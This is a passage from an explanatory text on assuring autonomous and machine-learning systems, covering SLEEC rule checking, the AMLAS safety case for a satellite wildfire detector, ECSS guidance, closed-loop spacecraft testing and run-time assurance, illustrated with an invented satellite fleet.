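The smoke alarm example showed a conflict between rules, and the unconscious user example showed an over-restriction. Rules can also be redundant. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. If two other rules already make it signal on the request and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, the 30-minute rule adds nothing. If the 20-minute limit were 40 minutes instead, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant.

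By this definition, ALMI's repaired rules still conflict. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds and the robot, which has two minutes to call, hasn't done so after 90 seconds, when the user falls and refuses help. R2 requires a call within two minutes of the alarm, but R3' now forbids one until two and a half minutes after it. The robot could avoid the conflict by calling sooner, but R2 doesn't require that. Calinescu and colleagues describe the finished robot as letting a smoke alarm override the ban. That priority is sensible, but it should be stated in the rule itself, where stakeholders can see it.

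To test LEGOS-SLEEC, Feng and colleagues used nine case studies, including ALMI, the dressing robot, a system for treating tree diseases and one that directs patients through an emergency department. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They produced 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before anyone ran the tool, which then took less than a minute for each set. It found:

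- 20 conflicts
- 8 redundancies
- 2 over-restrictions, both in a system that monitors whether drivers are paying attention
- 38 insufficiencies, with at least one in every case study.

These add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The difference may come from six insufficiencies that the stakeholders rejected as spurious, which the results table lists separately from the 38.

The conflicts are the best evidence that the tool is useful, because careful people had already read the rules without noticing them. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only under a particular combination of conditions, which human readers are bad at spotting. Finding insufficiencies depends more on people, since the tool can test only for unwanted behaviour that somebody has described. When the stakeholders fixed the problems, 60% of their changes to the rules were additions, so the checks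 mostly revealed omissions.

All eight stakeholders co-authored the paper, although they worked separately from the colleagues who built the tool. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the faults another careful reading would have caught. The method also misses some conflicts that arise indirectly through chains of rules. The study measured faults in the rules and did not measure whether any robot behaved better afterwards.

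### From the rules to a working robot

Engineers implement the rules by connecting each event and measure to something the robot can sense or do. Calinescu and colleagues also recommend labelling training examples as obeying or breaking the rules. A separate mechanism can enforce the rules while the robot is operating.

Verification checks whether the design obeys the rules. Engineers model the robot in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, and software checks the model's possible behaviour against each rule. In the ALMI example, a design team lets the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The software returns a sequence of events that breaks R3. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and calls for help only after five. The limit is four minutes because the user has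 assented. Engineers can see from a counterexample like this what to change, which they could not learn from a bare failure result.

The proof applies to the model, which starts from the event `HumanOnFloor`, when the robot has already detected the person. If the robot's fall detector misses 1 fall in 20, the robot can obey R3' perfectly and still leave that person on the floor. Evidence that the detector is reliable has to come from outside the proof.

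### Five requirements for the invented fleet

The operator of the invented fleet writes one requirement under each principle. All the figures are invented, and the operator derives the limit of 1 in 300 from its collision target.

| Principle | Requirement | Proxy | Measure | Way of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficence | When a manoeuvre cancels an emergency image, the fleet shall deliver a replacement within 12 hours in at least 95% of cases | Prompt emergency images | Share of cancelled images replaced in time | Simulate a year of orders and manoeuvres, then audit delivery records |
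| Non-maleficence | When a close approach needs a manoeuvre, the fleet shall fail to make it in no more than 1 in 300 cases | Missed manoeuvres | Misses divided by manoeuvres needed | Run independent simulated and recorded approaches |
| Human autonomy | A satellite shall cancel a planned manoeuvre within one minute of receiving a staff veto | Staff's power to veto | Time from receiving the veto to cancelling | Test the flight software on the ground and hold drills in orbit |
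| Justice | No satellite outside the fleet shall have to make more than one manoeuvre a year to avoid it, unless its operator agrees | Manoeuvres by others | Yearly count for each outside satellite | Compare both operators' records |
| Explicability | When a satellite plans a manoeuvre at least two hours before a close approach, the fleet shall send affected operators the new path within 15 minutes and before the satellite moves; with less time, it shall explain the manoeuvre within four hours | Notice of the new path | Time from plan to message, and whether the message came first | Run simulated approaches and inspect message logs |

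Writing the last requirement revealed a gap in the board's instructions, which covered two days' warning and 30 minutes' warning but nothing in between. An engineer could have picked two hours without telling anyone. The board should choose this figure, even though it looks like a technical detail, because it determines which neighbours get a chance to object.

As a SLEEC rule, the explicability requirement might begin like this:

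```
F1  when ManoeuvrePlanned then SendNewPath within 15 minutes
    unless (minutesToApproach < 120) then ExplainManoeuvre within 240 minutes
```

F1 is insufficient. A satellite could plan a manoeuvre, start it five minutes later and send the message after another ten, all without breaking the rule. A checker would find this sequence if the operator had listed "a satellite moves before its neighbours know" as a concern. The operator can repair the gap with another rule:

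```
F2  when ManoeuvrePlanned and (minutesToApproach >= 120)
    then not StartManoeuvre within 15 minutes
```

Together, the two rules require the message to come before the manoeuvre. If the warning comes at least two hours before the close approach, at least 105 minutes remain after the wait. The engineers still have to show that a manoeuvre that late can create enough distance.

The limit on missed manoeuvres would not work as a SLEEC rule, because such a rule has to hold every time and the limit is a rate over many cases. The operator could instead write a rule that every necessary manoeuvre must happen, then measure statistically how often the fleet breaks it. A rule for a satellite also cannot ensure that a person answers the phone.

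### How a checkable requirement can miss the point

Townsend and colleagues don't claim that a set of rules captures everything in a principle. A rule specifies some features of privacy or human autonomy and leaves out others, so a system can follow the rule and still violate the principle.

R3' fails in two ways. It bans calling for only one minute, so after 61 seconds the robot may call an ambulance against the wishes of a conscious adult. Shortening the ban solved the smoke alarm problem by removing most of the time for which a refusal counted. The more dangerous failure is that the robot may not have to call for someone who is unconscious. In Feng and colleagues' version of the logic, the robot checks an exception's conditions only at the moment of the trigger. If someone falls, refuses help and then loses consciousness, the exception already applies, and no rule requires a call unless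 the robot registers a new fall.

The invented fleet's justice requirement fails for a simpler reason. It counts the manoeuvres that other operators have to make, and a satellite without thrusters can't make any, so the fleet gets a perfect score for how it treats the satellites least able to avoid a collision. The operator needs another measure for these satellites, such as the collision risk that the fleet's manoeuvres add to each one. The veto can also work flawlessly while staff receive 40 alerts an hour and have no time to consider any of them. For every proxy, it is worth asking someone who bears the risk how the operator could meet the requirement and still treat them badly. Each plausible answer can become a concern for the checker or a new requirement.

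This process will never produce a complete set of rules. Calinescu and colleagues and Townsend and colleagues both cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Even if someone could think of every exception, a rule that listed them all would be too long to use. Townsend and colleagues suggest stopping when another round of changes would no longer increase confidence. This is reasonable, but a tired team can reach that point early, and Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria as future work. Until such criteria exist, the operator should record which situations the stakeholders considered and how the system behaves when no rule applies.

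Stakeholders may also fail to agree. Townsend and colleagues expect this but think discussion is still worthwhile, because it identifies exactly where people differ and gives the result some legitimacy. It may also show that the disagreement is deeper than anyone thought. Calinescu and colleagues go further and regard cancelling a project as a good outcome if stakeholders can't agree on its requirements. This gives every stakeholder some power in principle, but an operator with 200 satellites already in orbit is unlikely to cancel anything because a university objects.

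Suppose the university in the invented example objects to the two-hour line. Its small team works office hours, so nobody sees a message sent late on a Friday until Monday, and it wants two days' notice of every manoeuvre. The operator replies that many warnings arrive too late to give two days' notice. Both versions of the rule are consistent and testable, so no checker can resolve the disagreement and the board has to choose. It should record the university's objection beside the requirement, so that whoever approves the fleet knows that one neighbour never accepted it.

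## Producing evidence for a component that learns from data

A tester can check the invented fleet's five requirements without knowing how its software works. But tests only sample the operating domain, so engineers usually want a second kind of evidence. For ordinary software, they trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A model trained on data has no such lines, so the evidence has to come mainly from the data and from how engineers trained and tested the model.

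### Why tracing code doesn't work for a trained model

One requirement for the invented fleet is that a satellite must cancel a planned manoeuvre within a minute of receiving a staff veto. In ordinary software, engineers break this into smaller requirements, such as recognising the veto and deleting the thruster commands, until each is small enough for one function to implement. A reviewer can then read the function and see which requirement it serves. A test tool lists any lines of code that no test has run.

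Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* why this approach's three assumptions all fail for machine learning. An algorithm adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs match a set of labelled examples, so engineers don't build the network by dividing up requirements. People can't read the weights and find the ones that recognise a fire. Test coverage is also a poor measure of testing, because a network puts every image through much the same arithmetic. A single test image runs practically all the code but reveals very little about how the network will handle the next image.

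The training data defines much of the real requirement for a component that learns. If every fire in the training images is in a forest, the engineers have in effect asked for a forest-fire detector, even if their specification mentions cities.

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), guidance from the body that writes standards for European space projects, points out that most models always give the same output for the same input once training has fixed their weights. The main uncertainty is how they will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. Generative AI is harder to assure. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that its developers discover many of its abilities only after training, and that an outside supplier may change the model in ways the system owner can't control. An operator that trains a small image model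 and freezes it before launch avoids the risk of a supplier changing it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for such models is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages that run alongside development:

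| Stage | What the team does | What it must produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Decides which system safety requirements depend on the model | The requirements allocated to the component |
| Safety requirements | Turns them into measurable performance and robustness | Model requirements; results of checking that they fit the system's needs |
| Data | Specifies, collects and checks data | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results |
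| Training | Builds candidate models and selects one | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| Verification | Tests the model independently, or proves properties mathematically | Verification results; a log of methods and of how the team kept the data separate |
| Deployment | Puts the model into the system and tests them together | A log of expected errors; integration test results |

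Every stage also ends with a written argument that connects its evidence to a safety claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's pedestrian braking system, counts 34 artefacts. The guidance lists 23 of these as outputs and the rest as inputs and argument templates. A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one, for example to collect more images taken in bright sunlight.

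Developers train and tune the model on development data, then use internal test data to choose between candidates. Other people gather the verification data, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep this data from the developers, who could otherwise correct the model's answers to those particular examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

Mathematical proofs can supplement tests, but the properties they establish are often too narrow. For example, a proof might show that a network's answer stays the same when no pixel in one image changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues point out that this gives a user little idea of how well the network will perform in rain.

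### Requirements for a wildfire detector

In the ACTIONS project, the University of York and the company Craft Prospect tried the method on a satellite system. York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* describes a design in which eight small satellites orbit at 450 km and photograph the ground, with Oregon as the planned service area. A neural network on board marks pixels that show fire, and the satellite sends a short text alert to a ground station. An alert takes up 5 kilobytes and an image 20.4 megabytes, so sending 30 alerts takes only 0.12 seconds, while sending 30 images takes a whole eight-minute pass.

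The safety assessment identified two hazards: emergency services miss a fire, or they go to a false one. The team wrote four system requirements and derived requirements for the model from three of them:

| The whole service shall | The model shall |
| --- | --- |
| Locate a wildfire to within 200 m | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 m) or more outside the real fire |
| Inform emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | No requirement, since this depends on satellite passes and communications |
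| Identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellites photograph | Identify 95% of real fires that meet an accepted threshold for satellite data |
| Raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | Report a fire in a frame without one no more than 52 times a month |

Under a robustness requirement, the model must also achieve this across a range of land types, fire sizes and intensities, cloud cover, times of day and seasons. The team excluded deserts, the sea, night-time, faint fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres.

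Each row of the table is easy to trace, but the model uses up nearly all of the system's allowance for error. If the model finds exactly 95% of fires and the radio link then loses 2% of the alerts, the service reports only 93.1% of fires. The location requirement leaves 20 metres for all other sources of error. From 450 km, 20 metres spans about 0.0025 degrees, so the satellite must measure very precisely where its camera is pointing or match its images to landmarks.

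The false-alarm limit is too generous in a different way. NASA's existing service averages 52 false alarms a month for the entire United States, and the team applied that number to Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's land. Fires aren't spread evenly, but a reasonable limit for Oregon would surely be far below 52.

The operator of the invented fleet can avoid the first mistake by dividing the fleet's limit on missed manoeuvres between the thrusters and the trained model before training starts. The fleet may miss 1 manoeuvre in 300. If thrusters fail to fire in 1 manoeuvre in 1,000, the model that decides when to move may miss only about 1 in 429.

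### Images from another satellite

Under AMLAS, data requirements must cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the wildfire detector, relevance meant images with the resolution, format and viewing angle of the planned satellites. Completeness meant examples of every combination of conditions in the operating domain, with and without fires. Accuracy limited how far a label could be from the real fire, and balance concerned how many examples each combination should have.

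Completeness is the hardest to achieve because each added condition multiplies the combinations the data must cover. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues describe a model that recognises 43 types of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, a complete data set would cover 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical data sets will have gaps, but require the team to find them and explain why they are tolerable.

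The planned satellites had taken no images, so the ACTIONS team trained its model on images from an existing satellite, Landsat 8. The data set was large and covered many kinds of terrain, but all its images came from South America in 2018. An automatic procedure had labelled the fires, and nobody had corrected its mistakes by hand. The team warned that the procedure might label intense heat in cities as fire. The team accepted a small amount of error as normal for a large data set, although it had required correct labels on every image with a fire.

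Landsat 8 also passes over any given place at about the same solar time, in mid-morning, so its images can't show how the model performs in early morning or late afternoon light, both of which were in the operating domain.

### What the tests found

The first version of the network analysed tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed significant areas of fire. The team concluded that the training data had too few fires cut off by the edge of a tile, and switched to tiles of 48 by 48 pixels.

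On 1,000 internal test tiles, the final model had eight misses and no false alarms. The team took this to mean that it had found 99.2% of fires, but that is true only if every tile contained a fire. If fewer than 160 did, eight misses would put the miss rate above the 5% limit.

The number of false alarms also depends on how the team defined them. The team recorded a false alarm only if the model's fire-free area and the label's overlapped by less than 99%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. In a tile with no fire, the model could therefore mark 23 of the 2,304 pixels as burning, about two hectares at Landsat's resolution, without the team recording a false alarm.

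People from another organisation then collected verification images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Tokyo, southern New England and the Canadian prairie. They varied the land type, fire size and cloud cover. The model failed on every urban image, producing many false detections. It also put a fire in the wrong position in one non-urban image, and the team had yet to explain why.

The urban result is the best argument for independent verification data. Internal testing had found no false alarms, perhaps because the same automatic procedure labelled both the training and test data. If that procedure labels hot roofs as fires, a model that makes the same error will be scored as correct.

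The independent set had gaps too. Its fires were either smaller than 30 metres, which the team had ruled out of scope, or larger than 100 metres. It therefore didn't test fires between 30 and 100 metres, which were in the operating domain and include some that are still fairly small.

The team decided to record in the safety case that the model is unsuitable for urban areas. This is honest, but recording the limit doesn't stop a satellite from sending an alert about Portland. Someone also has to build the limit into the service and decide how to find out about fires at the edge of a city, where many people may be in danger.

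The model had not flown, so for deployment the team ran it in a simulation connected to real hardware, using Landsat images of Oregon. It had hoped to compare the results with NASA's fire records, but the two sets of satellites had photographed the area at different times. Instead, people inspected the images, in which active fire appears bright blue. Some patches were a duller blue, so the team counted errors by three standards, from generous to critical:

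| Standard | Missed fires | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The model made the same 921 detections in all three cases. The number of false alarms ranges from 0 to 96 depending on how a person interprets a shade of blue, so better ground truth would help more here than further simulation.

Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues conclude that the model "marginally missed" the false-alarm limit by the critical standard and met it by the other two. That is too favourable, because the limit of 52 is for a month and they describe these detections as coming from a single pass. Two passes with 27 false alarms each would exceed it. On the other hand, the requirement counts frames without a real fire, while the test counted separate patches, and several false patches could lie in one frame beside a real fire. The test therefore can't show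 whether the model meets the requirement.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* appeared in April 2022, before Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues submitted what they call the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component. Two of the four researchers also helped to write AMLAS, and nobody built a similar detector without it for comparison. Their project does show that a team can follow AMLAS and that doing so can uncover a serious fault.

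### Missed fires against false alarms

A network of this kind scores how likely each pixel is to be burning, and engineers choose the cut-off above which a pixel counts as fire. A lower cut-off catches more faint fires but also mistakes more hot roofs and reflections for fire. The choice of training data has a similar effect. The ACTIONS team included extra images with fires because burning pixels are rare, and a model trained this way tends to report fire more readily.

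The wildfire detector raised the alarm far more readily than the critical standard required. It made 825 correct detections and missed 7 fires, while the 95% requirement allowed it to miss 41. A higher cut-off might remove many of the 96 false alarms and stay within that limit. But the first fires it lost would probably be the small, faint ones that an early-warning service most needs to catch.

False alarms can also lead to missed fires. They may draw crews away from a real fire, and after enough of them, operators may ignore alerts or turn the system off. Suppose a more sensitive model finds 99% of fires instead of 95%, but its false alarms make the fire service ignore one alert in ten. The service then responds to only about 89% of fires.

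The invented fleet has a similar problem. Suppose it receives 20,000 collision warnings a year, of which 1,000 need a manoeuvre, and the operator trains a model to pick them out. As in the earlier calculation, suppose also that one manoeuvre in a hundred creates a new 1-in-10,000 collision risk. All these figures are invented:

| Cut-off | Missed manoeuvres | Needless manoeuvres | Expected collisions from misses | Expected collisions from manoeuvres | Total |
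| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 10 | 200 | 0.0030 | 0.0012 | 0.0042 |
| Low | 2 | 1,900 | 0.0006 | 0.0029 | 0.0035 |

Only the low cut-off meets the model's limit of 1 miss in 429. It reduces misses by 80% but total risk by only about a sixth, and most of the remaining risk comes from the fleet's own manoeuvres. The operator needs a limit on needless manoeuvres as well, or a reliable check on each new path before a satellite takes it.

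### The European space sector's handbook

ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations. Its handbook gives guidance on machine learning in space projects but excludes life-critical software, which ECSS calls Category A. According to ESA's *ECSS Update*, Airbus convened the working group, and a public review produced 180 comments.

ECSS recommends examining the data before choosing a model, and suggests a formal Data Readiness Review at that point. It also recommends starting with the simplest model that might work and considering solutions without machine learning. It generally advises against a data-driven approach when the equations are already well known, as they are for much of orbital mechanics. Asking whether machine learning is needed could save an operator a lot of assurance work, and AMLAS doesn't raise that question as directly.

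ECSS recommends a training set and a validation set, both for development, and a test set that engineers should use only once, to evaluate the best candidate. These three sets don't correspond to those in AMLAS. For fewer than 10,000 examples, a common split is 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. With more than a million, 1% each may be enough, which leaves 98% for training.

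Such percentages don't show whether the test is large enough. The invented operator needs 898 trials without a miss to support a limit of 1 in 300, all of them approaches that need a manoeuvre. If it sets aside 1,000 of its 10,000 recorded warnings for testing and one in 20 needs a manoeuvre, it has only about 50 useful trials.

ECSS also says engineers should keep artificially varied copies of real examples out of the test set, which rules out turning 90 recorded approaches into 900 test cases. Its advice to cover the whole operating domain, including worst cases, is sound, but a test set taken from the same collection as the training data can have the same faults, as the urban fires suggest. An operator should therefore add a verification set from an independent team, as AMLAS requires.

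ECSS recommends watching for changes in the data the system receives once it is running. Performance can fall even if every input stays within the tested range, because inputs the model handles less well may become more common.

The handbook goes further than AMLAS by proposing a specific design, the "safety cage". Engineers divide the system's possible states into safe, warning and catastrophic ones. Other processes run in parallel with the model so the system can react to a warning state before it reaches a catastrophic one. This is a form of run-time assurance. Engineers can write the checks in ordinary code and trace them to requirements in the usual way.

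A cage is better at blocking a bad action than at detecting a missing one. For the wildfire detector, a simple map check could hold alerts from cities for human review, but it couldn't find a fire the model had missed. In the invented fleet, a cage could reject a manoeuvre whose new path is too dangerous, but to catch a missed manoeuvre it would need its own calculation of the collision risk. If that calculation is reliable enough, the operator should ask what the trained model adds.

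ECSS does not intend the handbook as a binding standard. In October 2025, ECSS (2025) listed a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, *Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation*, among its documents in production or planned. ESA is also funding a project with KP Labs and Airbus to develop verification methods that could extend the handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard. The project is testing these methods on anomaly detection in satellite telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation. Where no binding standard applies, a customer who wants independent verification data should require it in the contract.

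### Evidence about the model and evidence about the system

The warning service would not meet its requirements even with a perfect wildfire model. It must report a fire within three hours of its start, but the model's operating domain excludes night. A fire that starts at dusk could burn until morning before the model receives a usable image.

Daytime coverage is doubtful too. The camera's frame is at most 32.5 km wide, and almost 900 strips of that width would be needed to circle the Earth at Oregon's latitude. Eight satellites cross that latitude about 245 times a day, including at night, so on average they would photograph a given spot once every three or four days unless they tilted towards it. The system could meet the 95% requirement despite this problem, because the requirement applies only to fires that the satellites photograph.

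None of this contradicts the component's safety case, which states that it assumes the system requirements are correct and leaves the rest of the service to a separate case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues also warn against using AMLAS in isolation. But a reader who sees "safety case" and "wildfire detection" in its title could easily think the case establishes more than it does.

York's companion method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), covers the whole system. Its eight stages start with the operating context and the scenarios in which the system could cause harm. The team then defines how the system can operate safely, derives requirements, and justifies the design. Later stages cover hazardous failures, what happens when the system leaves its intended context, and verification of the complete system. Within this process, AMLAS takes its requirements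 from the system analysis and returns evidence about one component. For the wildfire service, a SACE analysis would have to consider what happens at night and over cities before anyone relied on the model's test results.

In the invented fleet, the same approach would bring back the accident in which two satellites both climb to avoid each other. If each operator's test data assumes that the other satellite stays on its path, both models could pass every test without revealing the collision. The operators would have to run both systems in the same simulated encounter to find it.

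## Testing the whole system and limiting it in operation

A trained model can pass every test in isolation and still fail as part of a satellite, because each command it sends changes the situation it faces next. Engineers therefore test the complete system in conditions that gradually become more like orbit. Since tests cover only some of the situations that can occur, many designs also include run-time assurance, a separate mechanism that monitors the system in operation and blocks or changes actions that would break a set limit.

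### From simulation to orbit

Testers of spacecraft software often feed it data recorded from a simulation. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, explain that this isn't enough for software that makes decisions, because the recorded data doesn't change in response to the program's commands. A replay can show that the program runs on the flight computer and answers in time. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the satellite as commanded and calculates the next sensor readings from the result.

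Suppose the example fleet's avoidance software commands a manoeuvre, then repeats the command before new tracking data arrive. Both commands look right in a replay because the recording still shows the danger. Engineers can see the fault in a closed-loop test, where the satellite moves twice as far as intended, perhaps into the path of another object.

Hobbs and colleagues keep the loop closed at every stage on the ground:

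| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple simulation | The decision software | Bad decisions in rare situations, since thousands of runs are affordable |
| Detailed simulation | The same, with a model checked against spacecraft data | Effects of physical limits, such as how hard a wheel can turn |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer as well | Timing faults and errors in commands |
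| Hardware in the loop | Control board, wheels or sensors as well | Parts that respond differently from their models |
| Robotic emulation | Robots that copy the spacecraft's motion in a laboratory | Trouble with cameras, noise or physical contact |
| Orbit | Everything | Whatever the earlier stages left out |

Emulation in a laboratory can be more demanding than operation in space because scaling magnifies positioning errors. If one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in orbit, a one-centimetre error in a robot arm's position moves the simulated satellite ten metres.

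The later stages are slower and more expensive, and no ground facility can reproduce all the conditions of space. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) points out that a mistake in orbit can also create debris. Operators are therefore reluctant to launch a prototype just to test it. Engineers need enough tests to trust the software, but they can't get permission for the most informative ones until people already trust it.

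Simulation can also make a system look better than it is. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris, with 20 requirements covering things like where to grip and how hard. Some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation were not fully met on the physical testbed. Monitors running alongside the system detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced.

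Some constraints appear only once a spacecraft is in operation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful test in orbit of a neural network that turns a satellite to face a chosen direction. The team trained the network entirely in simulation for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. Before launch, the team learned that the satellite might misjudge the speed of its reaction wheels, which spin to turn it, below 350 revolutions a minute. In the first tests, staff could send commands only while the satellite was in contact with the ground, for about 12 minutes at most. Later they could run tests unattended, but for no more than 15 minutes. The team eventually used only part of its original network and retrained that part for the new conditions.

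The claim that an AI controller has "flown" can therefore mean very different things. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) contrasts LeLaR with an earlier project on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT, which tested software, timing and wheel commands in orbit, but in which the network never controlled the satellite in a closed loop. The review recommends that researchers report how much authority the network had, what supervised it and when operators intervened, and an assessor should ask for the same information.

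### Filtering an action or switching to a simpler controller

A ground-collision avoidance system in service on F-16 fighter aircraft since 2014 is an example of run-time assurance. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this case to make the point that run-time assurance doesn't require knowledge of how the main controller (here, a person) works.

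The mechanism has to act before the system reaches the limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking will save it. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed v, with a gap d and a maximum deceleration a, the safe states are those in which:

v² ≤ 2ad

*Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) applies a rule of this form to a 12-kilogram spacecraft that inspects another one. With a thrust of 1 newton, the spacecraft can decelerate at about 0.083 metres per second squared, so when 10 metres remain it must approach no faster than about 1.3 metres per second, ignoring orbital motion.

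There are two main ways to enforce such a limit. A filter changes the command as little as it can. Engineers write the safety margin as a function h, which is positive while the system is safe, and the filter solves this problem at every step:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_wanted‖, subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here u_wanted is the main controller's command, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The margin is allowed to shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

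The other way is to switch controllers. If the main controller is about to take the system into a state from which a simpler, trusted controller could not recover, the simpler one takes over completely. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

Filtering disturbs the mission less and can enforce several limits at once, but it takes more computation. Dunlap and colleagues timed several filters on a radiation-tolerant processor. The simplest never took more than 0.42 milliseconds on its own. A version that needs a more general solver typically took between 4 and 15 milliseconds, but sometimes reached the 60-second cut-off without finishing. They estimate that the inspection spacecraft needs a new command at most ten times a second, so it could miss 600 commands during one such delay. An assessor should ask for the longest time observed as well as the average.

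Switching needs less computation at run time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 0.028 milliseconds and a worst case of 4.13 milliseconds for the switching logic on a wheeled robot. The effort comes earlier, when engineers have to work out which states the backup can recover from. Overestimating that region makes the system unsafe, while underestimating it makes the backup take over too soon and the mission lose time.

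Hobbs and colleagues say that switching produces jerky control and that filtering removes the problem. Jäger and colleagues, who propose a switching design, say that filters also cause it, because small fluctuations near the boundary repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. Both could be right, since a filter that is smooth in a mathematical model may not be smooth with noisy sensors. Operators have to check this on their own hardware.

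False alarms matter with either method. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would make most pilots turn the F-16 system off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions, the system's purpose, third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. They also had to consider bad inputs, because if the navigation sensors failed, the system could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system must therefore not act when another system it relies on has failed.

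Some limits are much simpler. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an experimental computer on a spacecraft that usually gets power for less than an hour at a time and runs its experiments in isolated software containers. On InnoCube, a "safety cage" of the kind described earlier turns the network off if readings leave their set limits. The satellite then idles, which is a reasonable fallback for a short pointing experiment.

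Idling would be a poor fallback for the invented fleet, because a satellite that idles during a close approach may be hit. The fleet needs a backup that can plan a simple avoidance manoeuvre, and the operator has to decide when it takes over. Suppose the backup's manoeuvre needs 110 minutes to open up enough distance. If the backup takes over 115 minutes before the approach, it always falls within the exception for warnings of less than two hours, so neighbours hear about the manoeuvre only afterwards. If it takes over 130 minutes before the approach, it can tell the neighbours, wait the required 15 minutes and still move in time.

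Run-time assurance can also make updates easier. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers don't have to verify the limit again whenever they change the main controller, because the separate mechanism still enforces it. This could save a lot of testing for the invented fleet, which is updated monthly, but only for hazards that the mechanism covers. If the main controller and the backup use the same faulty tracking data, both can miss the same approach.

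### A neural network that avoided the Sun

The most detailed test of this sequence is a case study by Hobbs and colleagues, published in October 2026. Their satellite was a 6U CubeSat, roughly 10 by 20 by 30 centimetres, in low Earth orbit. A neural network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The network set the direction the satellite should face, and a conventional controller turned it there. LeLaR's network had more direct control because it commanded the wheels itself.

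The team trained the network on a textbook model of the satellite's motion and searched the same model for situations in which the network would fail. It then used a more detailed simulation of the actual spacecraft. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with flight-type hardware. In the hardware tests, a twin of the satellite's control board received the commands. The team skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the network did not interpret images or other sensor data.

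Hobbs and colleagues describe two faults, both found in the processor tests. The network was sending new directions too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so the team reduced the rate. The software also had an error in how it calculated the directions it sent. Both faults concern the connection between the network and the satellite, so a test of the network alone could easily miss them.

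Sets of ten and eight tests are enough to find faults of this kind but far too small to establish a failure rate. Even if all eight hardware tests had succeeded and were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 31%.

In orbit, the network kept the sensor near the chosen direction until the Sun approached, then turned it away and kept the required distance. The simulations and ground tests matched the flight closely. The satellite's orientation usually differed by less than 5 degrees, and it differed most while the satellite settled after big turns.

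Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. This goes further than their comparison supports, because they ran it after the flight, using the satellite's true starting conditions. They explain that nobody could have known those conditions precisely in advance, and that tests before a flight are mainly useful for estimating trends and expected bounds. A close match after the flight is good evidence that the models represent the satellite well. To show that the tests can predict behaviour, the team would have to publish the bounds before launch and then show that the flight stayed within them.

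The team also tried a performance monitor called BetterNet, a statistical model that estimates the network's likely performance from its internal activity. They fitted it to simulation data. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. A second score indicated that the situation resembled the simulations, so the monitor was not operating far outside the data it was fitted to.

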